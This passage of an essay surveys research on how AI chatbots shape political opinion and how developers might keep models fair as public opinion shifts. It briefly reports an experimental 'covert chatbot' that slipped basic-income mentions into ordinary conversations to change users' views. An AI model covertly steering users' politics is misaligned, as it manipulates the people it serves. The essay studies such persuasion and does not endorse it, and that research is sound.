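The covert chatbot had few chances to change opinions, because it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten participants never saw a mention. But participants whose habits gave it more opportunities to raise the subject didn't change their views more, so the rarity of mentions isn't the whole explanation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also found the covert chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

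This suggests a small *a* for most people, but the experiment doesn't fully settle it. The covert chatbot had to find a chance to bring up politics, while a cross-partisan model would influence people when they asked about politics themselves. Such questions are uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026 in which 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

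People also differ in how far they let a chatbot influence them. Suspecting it of political bias makes them harder to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers warned some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the other party, and it then persuaded them less. Knowing that AI wrote a message seems to make little difference. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved policy views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and a label saying that AI wrote them did not significantly change that.

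Americans in both parties already see most models as left-leaning. If that makes Republicans discount what chatbots say more than Democrats do, the two-sided loop would slowly move the midpoint to the right. No experiment has tested this, and a model that won approval from both parties might lose its reputation for bias before the midpoint moved.

### The *Financial Times* analysis

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* reported that AI chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and toward moderate, expert-aligned ones. According to James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch used AI models to play the users, gave half of them opinions based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80 percent of the old one plus 20 percent of the chatbot's position. Kotran (2026), who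 says the analysis prompted his interest in the subject, also calls it a simulation in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*.

That calculation is the first line of the two-line rule, with *a* = 0.2 and no outside evidence. A user at 10 who talks to a chatbot at 50 must end up at 18. So the analysis can show that chatbots' answers are more moderate than many people's opinions, but it assumes that people move toward those answers.

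Rosen-Birch objects that the experiments cited in support of the 20 percent figure used models told to persuade. The figure isn't absurd for that kind of conversation, since someone who starts at 50, hears the case for 100 and moves 10 points has gone 20 percent of the way. But the field experiment suggests that it is far too high for ordinary use. Hewitt and colleagues' finding on the partisan gap also counts against a general move to the centre. Metaxa and Engler cite further evidence against such a move, an analysis of Reddit's largest political forum in which ideological divisions grew after the release of ChatGPT, although hostility between the sides fell.

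### What else reaches people, and what nobody has measured

Chatbots are still a small part of what most people read and hear. Metaxa and Engler cite an estimate that AI models account for 2.9 percent of time spent online. People who get news from television, friends and several websites have many chances to see evidence that a chatbot left out, which keeps *w* above zero. Using several chatbots may help less than it seems, because Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how the six models they tested affected people's views.

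A balanced answer could also add variety by showing users arguments they hadn't seen. The two-line rule can't represent this because it gives the model a single position and only lets people move toward it. Someone who reads both sides of the school voucher debate might move in either direction, or keep the same view for better reasons.

Researchers have measured how conversations with models change users' opinions, including once in conditions close to ordinary use. They have also shown that training on ratings can change a model's positions, though with small models and ordinary ratings. No one has measured how users' changed opinions affect a panel's ratings. Apart from the indirect evidence in WildChat, repeated rounds of the whole loop have been studied only in equations and simulations.

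Models could influence the approval they are trained on even if people's political opinions stay the same. People who spend months reading balanced answers may come to expect them and rate other answers lower, so that the next panel of raters favours the style of the models already in use. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning some people to use such a chatbot for a few months, then comparing their ratings of a set of answers with the ratings of people who had not used it.

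## Ways to loosen the tie to present opinion

Surveying people more often only partly solves the problem if a model's answers influence the ratings that train its successor. Researchers and companies have also proposed changing what raters judge, who rates and when, and how developers test the answers. The question "Is the measles vaccine safe enough for schools to require it?" shows how some of these changes would work.

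### An evidence standard for questions of fact

The most direct change is to stop using approval to judge factual claims. The developer would set an evidence standard in advance, a rule for which research an answer must agree with and how confident it may sound. The developer would then use approval from both sides only for questions that the evidence can't settle.

Parts of the vaccine question are factual. Large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism. A seizure brought on by fever follows roughly one dose in 3,000 to 4,000, and measles kills between one and three of every 1,000 infected children. Under an evidence standard, an answer would have to get these facts right whatever either party thought of them. How much risk a state may impose on one child to protect others and how much say parents should have are questions of value.

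Whether a treatment is "safe enough" for the state to require depends on both facts and values. Someone who thinks the state should never impose a medical risk can accept all the safety data and still answer no. Raters also see the whole answer, so they may mark down its discussion of parents' rights because they dislike the facts presented with it. A developer could reduce this problem by excluding answers that omit the facts, then comparing approval among the rest.

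This remedy deals with anchoring and drift on factual questions. A model could have stated the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1954 instead of waiting for the public to accept it. The remedy also removes the penalty on a minority position that has good evidence. It would not have helped with a moral question such as interracial marriage, which 4 percent of people approved of in 1958.

The standard also needs judges to apply it, and in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andrew Hall argues that they should be independent of both government and AI companies. Forum AI, which Hall advises, has recruited experts from both parties and trains AI judges on their assessments. Hall wants models to be decisive when the evidence is overwhelming. On factual questions, that is a better aim than approval, but experts from both parties can share a mistake, as many did in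 believing that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion.

A written definition of neutrality still requires judgment. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gave AI judges an eight-part definition that included separating facts from opinions and not exaggerating fringe views, but the judges still had to decide which views were fringe. If the parties trust different sources, they may also disagree about the standard itself.

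### Whether training for truth produces a political lean

An evidence standard would be hard to defend to both parties if it pushed models toward one of them. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained 12 reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained models of three sizes on four data sets, which included science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the few political items they found. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. Eleven of the 12 gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

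*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that an honest model will look liberal because the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health fits the liberal position. The results by topic support this only weakly. In the models trained on true statements, climate change did not stand out significantly. The left lean was strongest on labour unions, and a model can't learn whether unions are good from scientific facts. Right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

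Fulay and colleagues also tested whether wording explained the lean, and found that it probably did for only one of the four data sets. They do not settle on a cause. The models were small by current standards, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. Still, the experiment suggests that training on facts can change how a model scores questions of value, even though an evidence standard is not supposed to affect those scores. This is a reason to keep approval from both sides as a check on the parts of an answer that involve values.

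### A different question for raters

Raters could instead answer the question from Stray's 2025 proposal: "does it fairly represent your view, among others?" Suppose an answer to the vaccine question states that large studies found no link with autism. It then explains that some parents suspect a link because they first notice signs of autism at about the age when children get the first dose, and sets out the case for letting parents decide. A parent who distrusts the vaccine could reject the conclusion and still find the description fair. Using this question might therefore keep the factual statement, which a plain approval question would have removed.

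The PARETO fairness ratings, which barely fell for balanced answers, support this. When participants explained what they liked about the balanced answers they rated highly, about 40 percent of their comments praised impartiality even when the rater disagreed with the answer, compared with 19 percent for the models' default answers.

But people don't fully separate these judgments. Stray and colleagues cite studies of news in which readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness mostly reflected one overall impression. On a factual question, a rater may also think a fair description of a view has to present it as a serious possibility. The distrustful parent would then still rate the answer low. PARETO contains no factual questions that could show how often this happens.

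The new wording mainly reduces the penalty on views held by people the developer already surveys. It may also slow drift, because a party's voters can change their position without changing what they consider a fair description. It doesn't help groups too small to appear in the panel.

### Mirrored prompts

A developer can also test for fairness without human ratings. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model two requests on one topic from opposing sides, such as an argument for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. An AI grader checks whether the model helped equally with both, acknowledged opposing views, and refused either request. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Scores for equal help ranged from 66 percent for Llama 4 to 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the grader, scored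 94 percent.

GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on 92 percent of pairs in a smaller check, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. Graders can agree and still be wrong, however, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

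*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley, turns this kind of comparison into a training method. One measure compares the framing of the two answers, and the other scores how helpful each answer is. The method uses both because a model can do well on framing by hedging everything, which treats both sides alike but helps neither, and can do well on helpfulness by arguing whatever it is asked to argue, which may slant every answer.

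| Qwen3-14B, a small open model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent framing | 21% | 62% |
| Helpfulness | 52% | 95% |
| Anthropic's test of equal help | 82% | 98% |

After training on about 1,000 prompts, the small model beat every large commercial model in the comparison on all three measures. Instructing Claude models to be even-handed worked less well, because they lost about as much helpfulness as they gained in consistent framing.

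Mirrored prompts can protect a minority position better than approval does. Once someone has written the pair, a view held by 4 percent of people counts as much as its opposite. A test that included interracial marriage in 1958 would have required an equally good case for each side. Changes in party opinion also don't directly affect the score, because the test doesn't use a panel.

Someone still has to choose the pairs, and that choice depends on present politics. The consistency researchers matched socialism with capitalism, Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and gun control with Second Amendment rights. These pairs make sense as opposites to an American in 2026. Someone listing controversies in 1958 might have left out a view with 4 percent support.

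The opposite mistake is to include a pair that doesn't deserve equal treatment. An essay claiming that vaccines cause autism and one denying it form a pair, but a model that made both equally convincing would mislead people. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so whoever chooses the pairs for the test has to decide where consensus exists now.

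The consistency method is also tied to the present through its examples. For each topic in the framing part of the training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the judge gave its best score to answers midway between them. If the parties moved and a developer generated new examples, the midpoint would move too. Anthropic acknowledges that its own test doesn't account for future changes in political debate, and suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion, which would strengthen the tie.

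Pairs also work best in a two-party country. *Polistemics* (2026) compared how models treated individual parties in Germany and the Netherlands. With good information, the models scored between 94 and 99 percent for every German party. When relevant information was missing, Alibaba's Qwen scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the other parties. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading rules in several languages and found that a model's neutrality also changes with the language of the prompt.

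### Frozen and refreshed panels

A developer who relies on approval ratings can at least record the date of each rating and keep the old ones. The developer could then train one model on an old panel's ratings and another on a new panel's. Where the two models give different answers, a change in opinion is a likely cause.

In the vaccine example, suppose that 10 percent of Republicans in an older panel thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, compared with 31 percent in Gallup's 2024 poll. Suppose also that everyone else accepted that the measles vaccine is safer than measles. The table shows estimated Republican approval, based on the PARETO averages for answers people agree with and answers they disagree with.

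| Panel | Answer stating that the vaccine is safer | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Older panel, 10% doubtful | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 2024 panel, 31% doubtful | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The frozen target favours the plain statement, and the refreshed target very narrowly favours treating the matter as open. Freezing gives the better result here because opinion moved and the evidence didn't. It would have given the worse result on smoking, where a panel frozen in 1954 would have kept rewarding "experts disagree" long after the public had accepted the link. Either target can reward a mistaken answer, so the developer has to find out why opinion changed before choosing between the two answers. On a factual question, the developer can check for new evidence. On a question of value, there may be no agreed test, and the best course is probably to tell users that the answer changed because opinion did.

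Averaging results from several panels would soften temporary swings. Republican support for free trade agreements averaged about 40 percent across Pew's 2015, 2016 and 2017 figures, well above the low of 29 percent. But averaging would also slow a model's response when people change their minds for good reasons.

Old panels have a practical limit, since nobody in them rated answers to questions that arose later. A reward model frozen in 2019 would have to predict how its raters would have judged an answer about Covid vaccines. New panels are fairly cheap. At the rates Stray and colleagues paid, a survey the size of theirs would cost about $17,000 to $22,000 in payments to participants. They released their questions and answers so that others could rerun the survey, but outsiders would have to recruit new people because the public data leave out participants' identities. A company that surveyed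 the same people each time could distinguish voters who had changed their minds from voters who had changed parties.

Dated panels let the developer see drift and try to correct it, but they don't end anchoring, because every panel reflects opinion at some date.

### Ratings after deliberation

Another option is to collect ratings at the end of a deliberative poll, in which randomly chosen citizens study an issue and discuss it in small groups. This process can change opinions considerably. In America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought roughly 500 voters to Texas for a long weekend, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80 to 40 percent. Ratings of AI answers collected after such an event would probably depend less on what party leaders had recently said.

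The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls groups like this "lossy representations" of the public, which keep its main features and blur some details. Small minority views are among those details. For example, if groups of 15 were chosen at random, just over half would include nobody who holds a view shared by 4 percent of people.

Deliberation could reduce drift, and it would loosen anchoring if good arguments changed people's minds. But it takes days, whereas the PARETO survey took about 12 minutes. Somebody also has to write the briefing, and participants would read different accounts of vaccines and autism depending on whether it followed the American Academy of Pediatrics or the current CDC website. Deliberation could also reduce trust, since voters who didn't take part may not approve of the answers participants came to prefer.

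The consistency researchers suggest a cheaper version. They point out that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus, and suggest that developers could aim for the policies a citizens' assembly would prefer, with language models playing the citizens. This would avoid the cost of gathering people for a long weekend, but the simulated citizens' opinions would come from a model's training data. That would bring back much of the tie to past opinion that deliberation was meant to loosen.

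### Forecasting how values change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to learn from history how moral values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, nearly all of it in English, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They then trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's text, producing 18 models that stand in for people of the past. They asked the models questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, and summarised each model's answers as 19 numbers.

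*ProgressGym* sets three tasks for a training method that receives one century's preferences at a time:

- Following: the trained model should match the values of the current century.
- Predicting: it should also match the values of later centuries.
- Co-evolving: the trained model influences the simulated people, and the method scores well if their values still develop as they did in history.

A developer who keeps refreshing a panel is doing the first task, following. Qiu and colleagues include the other two tasks because, they write, following alone "still tends to reinforce the *status quo*".

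They compared plain retraining on each century's preferences with extrapolation, which continues past trends into the future. They tested each approach with a separate reward model and with a method that learns directly from the preferences. The table gives the best score for each combination. Higher scores are better, but they aren't comparable across tasks.

| Task | Reward model, retraining | Reward model, extrapolation | Direct, retraining | Direct, extrapolation |
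|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Predicting | 23.3 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Co-evolving | 38.6 | Failed | 36.7 | 39.0 |

Extrapolation helped when training used a reward model, except in the co-evolving task, where it damaged the trained model's ability to follow instructions. Yet a method that made no forecast scored best at predicting. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive, and found that their historical models reflected past changes in values only to a limited extent.

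The scoring also treats whatever came later as progress. Someone extrapolating American opinion on alcohol in 1919 could have expected Prohibition to last. Because its steps are a century long, the method can't capture short swings like the one on trade. If it worked, it would address anchoring and the penalty on minority positions more directly than any other remedy here, but a model that told half the country its values were going to fade would be unlikely to win approval from both sides.

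Later work, such as *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, has concentrated on the feedback loop in the third task more than on forecasting.

### Publishing changes

Whatever target a developer uses, publishing its details would let outsiders check for drift. For a panel, these details would be the date, the question wording, how the developer chose the sides, and which answers changed after retraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) similarly argues that documenting the political mix of training data matters more than balancing it, because documentation lets people trace a model's behaviour to its source.

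Some of this already happens. Anthropic has reported political bias results for each of its models since February 2025. The researchers who studied consistency ran their own test on models as old as GPT-4.

Comparing published scores still takes care. Grok 4 got 96 percent on Anthropic's test in 2025, and Grok 4.3 got 53 percent when the consistency researchers ran it in 2026. Some or all of that drop could come from differences in testing, because the two teams used different graders and possibly different settings. A monitor would need to rerun the old model alongside the new one under the same conditions.

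Publishing helps people notice a problem but doesn't fix it. It could also help a faction influence the next panel by revealing which questions count.

### Approximate neutrality and openly partisan models

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues argue that no remedy could make a model fully neutral. They write that any response to a political question takes some position, and that even silence favours the stronger side. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

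| Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds useful information |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | Can confuse or frustrate users |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still persuade |
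| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | No personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching the user's own leaning | Reinforces what the user believes |
| System transparency | Publishing a model's overall leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offering many models with different leanings | Contradictory answers and more misinformation |

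A cross-partisan target is a form of reasonable pluralism in which survey results help determine what counts as reasonable. To make systems more transparent, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" listing a model's leanings on several dimensions, with separate labels for different countries. They recommend matching the method to the question, but concede that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" doesn't fit neatly into their decision procedure. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, says researchers still need to learn which approximations of neutrality users value.

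Neutrality through diversity would offer several openly partisan models instead of seeking a single acceptable answer. The models would compete, as newspapers do, and users could compare them or choose one they liked. This would benefit minority positions, because a model could argue fully for a view held by 4 percent of people without anyone else's approval. Fisher and colleagues note that such a market doesn't exist yet, since most models lean the same way, and that cost may keep some groups out of it.

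Partisan models could also drift more than a model trained for approval from both sides. In the simple midpoint model, if Republicans move by one unit, the answer with equal approval from both parties moves by half a unit. A model trained only on Republican approval would move by the whole unit.

Stray accepts partisan models but doesn't think they solve the problem. These models would direct people into filter bubbles. No company can work out the right stance on every dispute in every country, so a widely used model still needs a default for questions its designers never considered. When researchers asked language models which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, the answer depended on whether they asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

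A model might also be openly partisan and still earn trust from the other side. Stray and colleagues mention that mediators with close ties to one party in a conflict sometimes succeed, and they leave the question of whether an AI model could do the same to future work.
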